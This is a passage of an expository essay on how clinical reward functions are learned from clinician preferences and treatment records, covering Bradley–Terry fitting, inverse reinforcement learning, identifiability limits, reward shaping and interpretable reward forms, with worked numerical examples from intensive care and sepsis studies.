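# Interpreting clinical reward functions learned from human preferences, and testing whether they match human intentions

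## How a reward function is learned from clinical judgments

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to a patient state, a treatment step or an answer. Engineers train an artificial intelligence (AI) system to make that number large, so the system will tend to recommend whatever scores highly. In medicine the system is usually a decision aid, which might propose the next dose of a drug in intensive care or draft a reply to a patient's question. Designers can write the rule by hand, but nobody has fully written down the balance between survival, side effects and cost. Researchers therefore increasingly infer the rule from what clinicians and patients prefer, or from what clinicians do.

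The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* (Liu, Ngiam and Feng, 2019) applies them to clinical care. The decision-maker is the clinician, the state is the patient's condition (such as age, laboratory values and vital signs), and an action is a treatment. The reward is positive when the patient's condition improves and negative when it worsens or stays the same. A trajectory is the record of one patient's states and treatments over time, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it. A policy is a rule that says which treatment to give in each patient state. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return.

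In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues built a system with a well-known hand-written reward. The system chooses doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. As Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues describe in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021), the reward at the end of a trajectory was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after the onset of sepsis and −100 if the patient had died. Rewards were discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a death twenty steps ahead contributed about −82 to the return.

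### Why clinical rewards are hard to write by hand

A reward based only on survival is easy to define, but it omits most of the goals of medicine. Riachi and colleagues point out that it excludes secondary aims such as a shorter stay or a lower bill. It is also hard to learn from, because the outcome arrives only once, after a long series of treatment decisions. Where death is rare, most trajectories receive the same reward, so the algorithm has very few contrasts from which to infer which decisions affected the outcome. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, also warn of a "Pyrrhic victory", in which a system secures survival through aggressive intervention but the reward does not measure the quality of the recovery.

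Designers often respond by adding smaller rewards along the way, such as one for a fall in the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure in intensive care on which higher scores mean sicker patients. But each added reward needs a weight, and Xu and colleagues consider the published weights largely ad hoc. A hospital also can't test candidate rewards on patients to see which one produces good behaviour, as a games programmer would in a game.

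Even with perfect data on outcomes, the weights in a reward function would depend on preference. Zhong and Wang (2026) give two examples in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning*. After hand surgery, opioids relieve pain better than the alternatives but carry a risk of addiction, so a patient with a history of opioid addiction may prefer a weaker drug. People with epilepsy may accept sedation and dizziness if a drug controls their seizures well enough for them to keep driving. A student in a city might give up driving to avoid these side effects, then reverse the choice after moving to the suburbs. A reward that counts only pain relief or only seizures matches the usual form of medical evidence but leaves out the trade-off the patient faces.

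An invented formula makes the difficulty concrete. Suppose that a hospital scores a whole course of treatment by

R = 8S − 0.6T − 0.01C

where S is the probability of surviving five years, T is the expected number of severe side effects and C is the cost in thousands of dollars. Treatment A offers a survival probability of 0.60 with 1.0 expected severe side effects at a cost of $40,000. Its score is 4.80 − 0.60 − 0.40 = 3.80. Treatment B offers 0.55 with 0.2 side effects at $20,000, and scores 4.40 − 0.12 − 0.20 = 4.08. B comes out ahead by 0.28: it loses 0.40 on survival, gains 0.48 on side effects and gains another 0.20 on cost. Without the cost term B would still lead, but only by 0.08. Few clinicians could defend the numbers 8, 0.6 and 0.01 from first principles. Most could say which of the two treatments they would choose, and methods of reward learning start from judgments of that kind.

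### Direct comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

The most direct evidence is a preference pair, which is two trajectories, treatments or answers with a label marking the one a judge thought better. In the clinical version described in *Predictions, Policies, Rewards* (Pace, 2025), clinicians look at patient trajectories and say which ones lead to favourable outcomes. Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought this idea into modern machine learning with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, asked which clip was better, and fitted a neural network to the answers. They used comparisons instead of numerical scores because people found them easier to give in some tasks, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning.

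To get from labels to a reward, one needs a model of how a judge's choice depends on the reward. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the log-odds of preferring one option equal the difference between the two options' returns:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(R(B)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(B) − R(A)))]

The probability that a judge prefers B depends only on the difference between the two returns. It is one half when the returns are equal and approaches 1 as B's return rises above A's. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. In the running example, B's return is higher by 0.28, so the probability that a judge prefers B is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.28)), or about 0.57, and the formula predicts that roughly 43 judgments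 in 100 will favour A.

In practice the weights are unknown and the labels are what the analyst has. Fitting proceeds as follows.

1. Start from some set of weights and compute the return of both options in every pair.
2. Turn each difference in returns into the probability that the model gives to the choice the judge really made.
3. Multiply these probabilities over all pairs. The product is the likelihood, the probability of the whole set of labels under those weights. For convenience one takes logarithms, which turns the product into a sum: log L = Σ log P(chosen option preferred to rejected option).
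4. Change the weights so that log L rises, and repeat until it stops rising.

Machine-learning researchers usually minimise the same sum with its sign reversed, called the cross-entropy loss. In the example, the pair contributes log 0.57, or −0.56, to the original sum if the judge picks B, and log 0.43, or −0.84, if the judge picks A. The less expected label adds more to the loss and so changes the weights more.

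If the reward formula is linear in its inputs, a label for B moves each weight in proportion to 0.43 (the probability the model had given to A) times the difference between B and A in that input. B has lower survival, fewer side effects and a lower cost, so the fit lowers the weight on survival and increases the penalties for side effects and cost. One label is not enough to tell which of these three differences led the judge to choose B, and even a large set of labels may be consistent with several different reward functions.

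The rate of disagreement among judgments sets the scale of the fitted reward. If 57 out of 100 judges choose B, the best-fitting reward gap between the two options is log(57/43), about 0.28. If 80 choose B, it is log(80/20), about 1.39. If all 100 do, the gap grows without limit unless the analyst adds a penalty on large values, as Christiano and colleagues did. A large number in a fitted reward can therefore mean that people care a great deal or only that they answer consistently.

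The model assumes that a judge has a single score for each option and errs only through random noise, with errors becoming less likely as the gap between the scores widens. When the analyst pools labels from several judges, the model also assumes that they all share the same scores. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This lowers the probability for B in the example only from 0.57 to 0.56, but it caps the probability at 0.95 however large the gap. They added up rewards without discounting, which assumes that raters don't care when things happen within a clip. That assumption is harmless for two seconds of a video game, but it is substantive for a course of chemotherapy, where an early side effect and a late one may matter quite differently to the patient.

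Their raters could exclude a pair by marking it as impossible to compare. A clinical study that copied this rule would risk losing the hardest trade-offs, which an analyst most needs to learn about. Clinicians would also need more time than the contractors, who answered in three to five seconds, because comparing two stays in intensive care requires reading both. Pace treats the cost of expert labels as the main obstacle to using the method in practice.

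### Clinicians' recorded decisions

Hospitals have records of millions of treatment decisions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from such decisions by assuming that the clinicians who made them were roughly trying to maximise it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, framed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

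Later versions relax "optimal" to "near-optimal" and put a probability on each decision. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on a standard form:

P(treatment a in state x) = exp(Q(x, a)) / Σ exp(Q(x, a′))

Here Q(x, a) is the reward for giving treatment a now plus the expected return afterwards if good decisions follow, and the sum in the denominator runs over every treatment a′ the clinician could have given. The analyst again looks for the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable. With only two treatments available, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model with Q in place of R.

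A judge who compares two trajectories sees both, but a treatment record shows only what one patient received and what followed, so the analyst has to estimate what other treatments would have done. Inferring a reward from these records also requires a stronger assumption, that every dose is evidence of what the clinician was trying to achieve. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, object that expertise and institutional protocols vary too much for that. Riachi and colleagues raise the more basic objection that if current practice defines good treatment, the learned reward is a poor guide to improving on it. Keeping only the patients who did well doesn't easily solve this, because it tends to remove the severely ill from the data. Riachi and colleagues still regard the method as a useful starting point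 for reward design.

Missing information can make the method learn the wrong reward function even when every clinician decides correctly. Benac and colleagues imagine two drugs, one right for patients with low blood pressure and the other for patients with high blood pressure, and doctors who always choose correctly. A quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, but the dataset omits blood pressure. Fitted to these records, the formula above reproduces the 75-to-25 split by giving the second drug an advantage of log 3, about 1.1, for every patient. A quarter of the correct decisions then look like mistakes. The same records also fit the explanation that the doctors made no mistakes and the database lacks a column. The data cannot show which explanation is right, so the analyst has to decide whether to trust the records or the doctors. Benac and colleagues trust the doctors and measure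 how much unrecorded information would be needed for their decisions to look optimal.

A newer kind of record, between a decision and a comparison, comes from clinicians overriding an AI system's recommendations. It shows both the option the clinician rejected and the one she ordered. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes treating these overrides as implicit preference signals and using them to update the reward. Earlier work on sepsis tended to count a clinician's departure from the learned policy as the clinician's error. An override is better evidence than an ordinary prescription because the rejected alternative is known. The analyst must still assume that the clinician rejected the recommendation on its merits, rather than for a reason such as the drug being out of stock.

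### Scores from notes and questionnaires

Clinicians' written accounts of how a patient fared can also be turned into scores. Tan and colleagues had a language model grade discharge summaries from 1 to 5, then treated the patient with the higher score as the winner of each pair. This let them fit a Bradley–Terry model without asking anyone to compare patients. The method is appealing because it produces many pairs. Two patients with the same score form no pair, but a thousand patients spread evenly over the five grades still yield 400,000 pairs.

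However, no clinician compared those patients with each other. The method assumes that whoever wrote a summary recorded a fair judgment of the patient's course, and that the reader, human or machine, interpreted that judgment correctly. It also assumes that a good course is evidence of good treatment, although some patients recover mainly because they were less ill to begin with.

Zhong and Wang use questionnaires to ask patients how far they agree with certain statements or how much certain activities matter to them. From the answers, they estimate a hidden preference H for each patient at each stage of treatment. Their reward is a weighted sum much like the running example, Φ(H) × efficacy + (1 − Φ(H)) × toxicity, where the function Φ turns H into a weight between 0 and 1 and a higher toxicity score is better. A patient with a weight of 0.8 cares four times as much about efficacy as about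 toxicity. The running example uses the same weights for everybody, but here they differ between patients and can change as the illness goes on. The method assumes that general statements about one's values reveal how one would trade off concrete outcomes. Zhong and Wang evaluated it on simulated patients, whose preferences follow the model by construction, so this assumption has not yet been tested on real patients.

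### Prediction, readability and intention

A fitted reward function raises three separate questions, whatever evidence it was learned from: whether it predicts the labels, whether a person can understand it, and whether it matches what people intended.

Prediction is the easiest to measure. Held-out accuracy is the share of unseen preference pairs or clinician actions, drawn from the same data source, that the learned model predicts correctly. Disagreement between people limits this accuracy. If 57 of 100 judges prefer B, no reward function can score above 57% on that pair. Accuracy also does not reflect the size of the reward gap, since gaps of 0.28 and 1.39 in favor of B both predict B and score the same.

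How easily people can interpret a reward function depends on its form. Anyone can check the three weights in the running example with a calculator. A neural network with thousands of weights may predict the same labels equally well, but a clinician could not interpret the individual weights.

Whether a reward function matches human intentions depends on both the clinicians who supplied the labels and the patients who will live with the result. In the running example, one additional severe side effect lowers the reward by 0.6 points, as much as losing 7.5 percentage points of five-year survival. A patient might find that tradeoff absurd even if the formula predicted every clinician's choice. The clinicians may have been considering the hospital's budget, or side effects that trouble doctors more than patients.

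A study of intensive care shows that a good score on the first two questions can leave the third mostly unanswered. Yu and colleagues (2019) used inverse reinforcement learning to recover seven weights for a reward that covered vital signs, hours on a ventilator and whether the breathing tube was removed successfully. According to Riachi and colleagues, the resulting policy agreed with clinicians on 99.6% of ventilation decisions and 54.2% of sedative doses. A policy trained with seven equal weights agreed on 99.7% and 53.5%, although the two sets of weights were very different.

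## What preference data can and cannot determine

Yu and colleagues' two sets of ventilation weights were very different, yet the resulting policies agreed with clinicians almost equally often. Evidence often fits more than one reward function in this way. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the term "feasible set" for all the rewards that are equally plausible given the evidence. More evidence can shrink this set, but Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, showed that for most common kinds of data several rewards remain even when the data are unlimited. This does no harm if the remaining rewards all lead to the same treatments, but it matters when they lead to different decisions about a patient or a drug that the data don't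 cover.

### Changes that the evidence or the best policy cannot reveal

Adding the same number to every option's score does not change the judges' predicted preferences or the policy's choices. If the hospital in the running example adds 5 points to both treatments, B still leads by 0.28, and the model still predicts that 57% of judges will prefer it. A score therefore has no meaning by itself, and a negative return does not necessarily mean a bad outcome.

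A constant added to the reward at every step can change which trajectory has the higher return, because longer trajectories accumulate more of it. Suppose one stay in intensive care lasts 3 days and has a return of 5, while another lasts 10 days and has a return of 4. Adding 0.2 per day, without discounting, raises the returns to 5.6 and 6.0, so the longer stay now has the higher return. Preference pairs can reveal such a constant only if the two trajectories differ in length. An analyst who shows clinicians only 24-hour excerpts therefore learns nothing about the constant, but it will still affect a policy trained on whole stays. A positive constant rewards prolonging the stay, and a negative one rewards ending it, whether by discharge or by death.

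Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. Doubling the weights in the running example, however, widens B's lead to 0.56 and raises the predicted share of judges choosing B from 57% to 64%. If the Bradley–Terry formula is exactly right, an analyst can recover the scale of the rewards from the observed share. If judges never made mistakes, their choices would reveal only the order of the options, and any positive multiple of the reward would fit. Skalse and colleagues conclude that noisy comparisons carry more information than noiseless ones, but this depends heavily on the noise having the assumed form. An analyst who estimates the noise from the same labels loses the advantage. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves for one such model that multiplying the average rewards and their spreads by the same number leaves every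 predicted choice unchanged. The proposed remedy is to collect extra labels in which judges assess each answer separately against two fixed standards.

Potential-based shaping moves reward from one step of a trajectory to another:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here, s is the patient's state before treatment a, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor. The potential Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state, as long as it is zero once the trajectory has ended. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that this change preserves the best policy, and that no other added reward is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about how patients move between states.

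A two-step example shows why. Let γ be 0.9, and let the reward at the second step be 100 for survival and −100 for death. The patient starts severely ill, with a potential of 20. One treatment stabilises her, raising her potential to 60, and she survives. The original rewards are 0 and 100, so the return is 0.9 × 100 = 90. The shaped rewards are 0.9 × 60 − 20 = 34 and 100 − 60 = 40, so the shaped return is 34 + 0.9 × 40 = 70. Under another treatment, she deteriorates to a potential of 10 and dies. The original return is −90. The shaped rewards are −11 and −110, so the shaped return is −110. Shaping lowers both returns by 20, the potential of the starting state, so the gap between the treatments is still 180. But someone who read the shaped rewards step by step would think that stabilising the patient mattered almost as much as saving her life, although the original reward gave stabilisation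 no value of its own.

Intermediate rewards that are not potential-based can change what the system does. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a simulated bicycle that received a bonus for riding towards its goal and no penalty for riding away. It learned to circle the starting point. Riachi and colleagues found that two groups working on sepsis had added intermediate rewards, based on severity measures or predicted mortality, that were not potential-based. A bonus for each fall in the SOFA score with no equal penalty for each rise would create the same problem, since the system would earn more from a patient who kept worsening and recovering than from one who stayed well.

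Recorded decisions cannot reveal shaping, because it lowers Q(x, a), the value of giving treatment a in state x, by the same amount Φ(x) for every treatment. That amount cancels from the numerator and denominator of the formula for the probability of a clinician's decision. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result that records, however rich, determine the reward only up to a potential of this kind.

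Preference pairs can determine more about the reward, depending on what the judges see. Shaping subtracts the same Φ from the returns of two complete trajectories that start in the same state, so comparing them reveals nothing about shaping. Excerpts from the middle of a stay are more informative, because an excerpt's return also depends on the potential of its final state. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons of all possible excerpts would determine the reward for everything that can happen to a patient.

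The length of a stay also matters. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that adding a constant c to the reward at every step is the same as shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. This doesn't change the best policy in a process that never ends. But a hospital stay ends, and its final state must have a potential of zero, so adding the constant can change the best policy.

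Recorded decisions may also fail to determine a treatment's value at a new hospital, because they reflect only the average reward over the treatment's possible results. Suppose that half the patients given a drug recover and half relapse, and that the records imply an average reward of zero. Rewards of +10 for recovery and −10 for relapse fit the records, but so do 0 and 0, or −10 and +10. At a hospital where 80% of patients recover, these three pairs give the drug average rewards of +6, 0 and −6. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when rewards depend on the resulting state, the learned reward can take essentially any value wherever the new setting's transition probabilities differ from the old ones.

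### Side effects and cost that rise together

The gaps described so far come from the type of evidence, but others come from the particular patients and treatments in a dataset. In the running example, treatment A had 0.8 more severe side effects than B and cost $20,000 more, which is $25,000 per extra side effect. Suppose the same ratio holds throughout the data, perhaps because most of the extra money goes to treating the side effects. With cost measured in thousands of dollars, an extra side effect then always changes the score by w_T + 25·w_C, where w_T is the weight on side effects and w_C is the weight on cost. The true weights make this −0.6 − 0.25 = −0.85, and every other pair of weights that gives −0.85 fits the labels equally well.

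A new drug offers the same survival as the existing one and 0.8 fewer severe side effects, but costs $60,000 more.

| Weight on side effects | Weight on cost | B's lead over A | New drug's lead over old | Predicted share choosing the new drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.60 (true) | −0.010 (true) | 0.28 | −0.12 | 47% |
| −0.85 | 0 | 0.28 | +0.68 | 66% |
| 0 | −0.034 | 0.28 | −2.04 | 12% |
| +0.15 | −0.040 | 0.28 | −2.52 | 7% |

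All four rewards give the same result for A and B but different results for the new drug, and the last one rewards side effects. Held-out accuracy does not reveal the problem because the held-out pairs follow the same ratio. In real data the ratio would hold only approximately, so the labels would favour some weights over others, but so weakly that a handful of patients could change which ones. A fitted weight can therefore end up with the wrong sign.

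Most methods return one member of the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case error over the set. If the analyst assumes that neither side effects nor cost can be desirable, the last row is excluded and the new drug's lead lies between −2.04 and +0.68. The midpoint, −0.68, then has the smallest worst-case error, 1.36. The same calculation for A and B gives a worst-case error of zero. The data are therefore adequate for choosing between A and B but nearly useless for deciding about the new drug, and the analyst can see this from the calculation before anyone acts on the reward.

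A comparison that breaks the pattern is a better remedy. If 47 of 100 judges choose the new drug, the log-odds are −0.12, and only the true weights satisfy both equations. With sampling error, the weight on cost could still be anywhere from about −0.015 to −0.005, but that range excludes the three false rewards. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for linear rewards. A few comparisons are enough in principle, but real datasets need many more because nobody knows in advance whether the reward is linear or which comparisons to ask for.

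### Separating aims from errors

Choices reflect both what people want and their mistakes in pursuing it. Suppose a clinician gives each severe side effect a weight of −0.6 but believes they happen twice as often as they do. Her choices will match those of a colleague with accurate beliefs and a weight of −1.2. An analyst who assumes her beliefs are accurate and fits a reward to her decisions will estimate −1.2, and more decisions of the same kind will only make the analyst more confident in that number.

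*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) turned this into a general argument. It describes a person by a reward and a "planner", which covers all the reasoning and bias that lead from the reward to behaviour. Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The same decision to treat an infection with antibiotics could come from a doctor who wants her patients to recover and chooses treatments well, one who wants them to die and chooses as badly as possible for that goal, or one who wants nothing and prescribes by habit.

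Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only a few instructions, so a malicious doctor is about as simple an explanation as a benevolent one. A doctor who prescribes by habit is probably a simpler explanation than either, since a realistic account of human bias needs a lot of detail. Observing the same doctor in more settings doesn't necessarily identify the right explanation either.

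Direct comparisons have a milder version of the problem. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of a choice as η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference in reward a judge would find after full deliberation, β is the attention given to the comparison, and η is a default tendency, such as favouring a familiar format. If η is zero, a 57% majority could mean that judges paid full attention (β = 1) to two nearly equal treatments, with a gap of 0.28. It could also mean a gap of 2.0 and attention of only 0.14, perhaps because the harm appears late in a long record. No model fitted to the labels alone can separate reward, attention and default.

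Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose treatment X is truly better than Y, and Y better than Z. Judges choose X over each of the others only 52.5% of the time, because the advantages of X are hard to see. The advantage of Y over Z is obvious, and 62% choose Y. Every majority is correct. But if the judges see each pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks treatments by their total wins, so it puts Y first, with 109.5 wins per 200 comparisons against 105 for X. Xing gives an example with the same structure and a partial test. If a single score explains the choices, the log-odds around any loop of options must add up to zero. In the treatment example they add up to 0.49. Human votes between language models on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, fail this test by more than chance would explain, though inattention is not the only possible cause. Response times offer some extra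 evidence, since in a perceptual experiment they carried information about the size of the gap between options that single labels did not.

Adding more experts helps only if the analyst assumes something about them. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each expert a trust weight, which is negative for someone whose labels are consistently backwards. Reversing both the reward and every trust weight leaves the predicted labels unchanged. The method therefore assumes that the reliable experts outweigh the others.

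That condition is easy to accept in most hospitals, and this is the main reply to the impossibility argument. The argument concerns data interpreted without any assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that minimal assumptions about the reward and the planner will allow data to determine the rest. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) similarly argues that studying clinicians' behaviour requires some assumptions, but not that clinicians are perfectly rational. An analyst can fix some parts of the model and estimate others, such as how biased a clinician's beliefs are.

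A modest assumption might limit how far clinicians fall short of the best possible return. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines the set of rewards consistent with such a limit. The limit alone is not enough, because a reward of zero for everything makes every treatment optimal and so always satisfies it. Also assuming that survival has some fixed positive reward rules this out. Asking the clinician how often she expects side effects would show that the excess in the doubled weight came from her beliefs.

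I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, but the same data cannot check the assumptions on which it rests.

### How to read a fitted reward

A single coefficient means little on its own because its size depends on how consistent the judges were. If they had been twice as consistent, the −0.6 on side effects would be −1.2, but the survival coefficient would also double, so a severe side effect would still offset a gain of 7.5 percentage points in survival. Rescaling the coefficients doesn't change ratios like this one, and their units let a clinician question whether the tradeoff is reasonable.

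They are still vulnerable to inputs that move together. In the first three rows of the table, where the survival weight is fixed at 8, a side effect is equivalent to losing 7.5, 10.6 and 0 points of survival, respectively. The data do determine the combined weight of a side effect and the $25,000 that always accompanied it, which is equivalent to losing 10.6 points in every row. An analyst should report that combined figure and say that the data can't divide it between the two.

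Refitting the model helps show which figures are stable only if the refits differ in more than their random starting points. Analysts often add a small penalty on the squared weights, which picks one member of the feasible set. That penalty puts nearly all of the 0.85 on cost if cost is measured in thousands of dollars, but on side effects if cost is measured in hundreds of thousands. Repeated fits in either unit would agree closely, but the agreement would come from the choice of unit. Useful refits vary the units, the penalty and the sample of patients.

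For rewards that accrue over time, it is safer to compare the values of two treatments in the same state, because shaping cancels out of the difference. Even a figure that passes all of these checks depends on the assumptions that every refit shares. If the clinician overestimates side effects, for example, every refit would produce the same doubled weight on them.

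## Reward functions built to be read

Clinicians cannot read the weights of a neural network, so some researchers restrict the reward function, before fitting it, to a weighted sum, a decision tree, one curve per measurement or a list of priorities. Each restriction rules out some preferences that clinicians may have. When clinicians do hold such preferences, fitting produces the closest reward function that the form permits, which can be easy to read but wrong.

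### Weighted sums

The reader of a weighted sum sees one number per outcome, and the ratio of any two numbers gives an exchange rate. Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, put the weights on what a doctor could expect from each treatment. For a cancer patient with history h, the reward for treatment a is

R(h, a) = w₁U(h, a) + w₂Z(h, a)

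where U is the predicted tumour volume at the next step and Z is the predicted level of side effects. Both weights should be negative, and a larger weight on tumour volume describes a doctor who treats more aggressively.

The algorithm starts with a network that predicts outcomes under each treatment and corrects for confounding by indication, the distortion caused by sicker patients receiving more treatment. It then picks random weights for the reward function, finds the best policy for them, and compares that policy's average outcomes with the clinicians'. It adjusts the weights to reduce the difference and repeats the process until the averages nearly match.

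Bica and colleagues first tried this on 10,000 simulated trajectories with known weights of −0.3 on tumour volume and −0.7 on side effects. Over ten runs, their method recovered the weights well. A version without the correction for confounding found the right balance, but its estimates varied much more, and a version that ignored the patient's history failed. Even these known weights need careful interpretation, because the simulation divides each outcome by its range, about 50 units for the tumour and 15 for side effects. The true weights therefore make one unit of side effects as bad as 7.8 units of tumour volume, while equal weights would make it as bad as 3.3 units.

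The real data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Among 6,631 patients who received antibiotics, lowering the temperature had the largest weight, followed by the white blood cell count. This fits medical guidelines, since fever and a high count both suggest infection. But with a single weight on temperature, a reward that rises as a fever falls keeps rising below 37 degrees, so it scores a dangerously cold patient above a healthy one. If few patients in the data were cold, this flaw would barely worsen the fit.

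The method also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. A short list of weights doesn't show whether a variable is missing from the records, as one is in Benac and colleagues' blood pressure example. Bica and colleagues acknowledge that their weights stay fixed over time. But even weights that change, like Zhong and Wang's, cannot represent a safe range on their own.

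Designers can build the safe range into the inputs. *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) uses seven reward terms based on limits from hospital guidelines, such as a respiratory rate of at most 30 and a heart rate of at most 130. One term rewards vital signs that stay within their limits, another penalises sudden changes, and the rest concern time on the ventilator and the conditions for removing it. Only the seven weights are learned from the data, so the fit could not show whether clinicians actually start to worry at a lower respiratory rate, such as 25.

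Yu and colleagues first tried to match average outcomes, but the policy did not converge. They attributed this to variation in the length of stays and number of intubations, which depend on much more than the doctor's aims. They then used a Bayesian method, which starts by treating all weights as equally plausible, then raises the probability of those that make the recorded decisions more likely. In principle, this gives the reader a range for each weight instead of a single number.

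The researchers concluded that clinicians pay more attention to heart rate and respiration than to oxygen levels. The evidence for this is thin, because seven equal weights reproduced the decisions about as well as the learned weights did. The data also excluded patients who were not successfully discharged, so the reward reflects no decisions from stays that ended in death.

One weight in this reward is harder to interpret than it looks because it covers respiratory rate, heart rate and blood pH together, and the formula measures each sign's distance from its limits in that sign's own units. With illustrative limits of 10 to 30 for respiratory rate and 7.3 to 7.5 for pH, a rise in respiratory rate from 20 to 40 lowers that part of the score by about 1. Unless the analyst rescales pH first, a fall in pH from 7.4 to 7.0, which is severe acidosis, lowers it by only about 0.002, so even a large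 weight on this term would show almost nothing about how clinicians regard acidosis.

### Decision trees

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, wanted to know what doctors were aiming for when they gave fluids and vasopressors to 16,502 adults in MIMIC-III. They represented the reward function as a decision tree, which sorts patients into groups by a series of tests and gives everyone in a group the same reward. They chose this form after interviewing intensivists, who tended to describe a blood pressure as acceptable or concerning.

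Their tree used five features: mean blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine (a marker of kidney function) and lactate (which rises when tissues lack oxygen). The fit placed two cut-offs on each feature, dividing it into low, medium and high ranges, and gave a weight to each of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A penalty on the size of the weights left 73 weights non-trivial. A heat map shows each combination as a column. The worst combination is low blood pressure and low urine output with a high heart rate and medium lactate and creatinine.

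They fitted the reward by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. One model is trained to distinguish the clinicians' recorded steps from steps that the current policy generates. Its output supplies the reward, the policy is trained to increase that reward, and the cycle repeats until the model can hardly distinguish the two. A separate term absorbs potential-based shaping, so the tree describes only how good each state is.

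A practising intensivist then examined the result. He confirmed that these treatments aim to raise blood pressure and urine output, and the cut-off for low urine output matched the level at which he would act. The cut-off for low blood pressure, about 47, was lower than he expected, but he thought it could make sense because a doctor might act at 55 to avoid reaching 47. He rejected some of the intermediate rewards, in which a bad creatinine level counted for more than a bad blood pressure. Fluids and vasopressors can do little about creatinine, so a doctor would be unlikely to choose them for that purpose.

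A separate check supports his objection. When Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez refitted the model, the combinations with extreme rewards stayed much the same, but the order of the intermediate ones changed. The data had therefore not determined that order, which was the part he rejected. His approval is weaker evidence, because he was only one reader, he knew what the treatments were for, and he found a reason to accept a cut-off that had surprised him.

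A tree of this kind can express combinations, such as low blood pressure being worse when urine output is also low. But the reward is constant within each range, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten features with three ranges each would need 59,049 weights, and 29 features would need about 69 trillion.

In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) use a four-step algorithm to learn reward trees from preference pairs. They keep the trees small by adding only the tests that help.

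1. Estimate a score for each trajectory from the pairs, using a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model.
2. Spread each score evenly over the time steps of its trajectory, and give each group of states the average of the shares that fall in it.
3. Split groups one at a time, each time choosing the test that most reduces the squared error, up to a set maximum.
4. Remove splits in reverse order, and keep the tree with the smallest sum of labelling error and a fixed charge per group.

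The second step has a drawback in medicine. Suppose that one patient has normal blood pressure for eight hours and low pressure for two, and the stay scores +10. Another has low pressure for eight hours and normal pressure for two, and the stay scores −10. Hourly rewards of about +1.67 for normal pressure and −1.67 for low pressure would reproduce both scores, but the averaging gives +0.6 and −0.6 because it credits the first patient's two low-pressure hours as much as the eight normal ones. A brief crisis that occurs mostly in otherwise good stays would receive a positive reward. Bewley and Lecue worked on standard control problems, where this may matter less.

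Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, fitted a whole tree at once with the Bradley–Terry likelihood. In one of their tasks, a policy must balance a pole on a cart and keep the cart on its track. The preference labels reflected both aims, but in the training data the pole usually fell long before the cart could leave the track. The fitted tree had only three tests, so a reader can see that nearly all of its decisions depended on the angle of the pole.

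Policies trained on this tree scored a perfect 200 from the usual starting position. When the cart started near the edge of the track, they scored 7.7, while policies trained on the true reward scored 172. A neural network reward had the same fault and led to a score of 20.7. Kalra and Brown could detect the network's fault only by training a policy and watching it fail, but they could see the tree's missing test before training, although they already knew what to look for.

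### One curve per measurement

A generalized additive model keeps the ranges and gives up the combinations. It adds up one curve for each measurement:

R(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₂₉(x₂₉)

The reader can plot each curve and see, for instance, that the reward for temperature peaks between 36 and 38 degrees. A weighted sum is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

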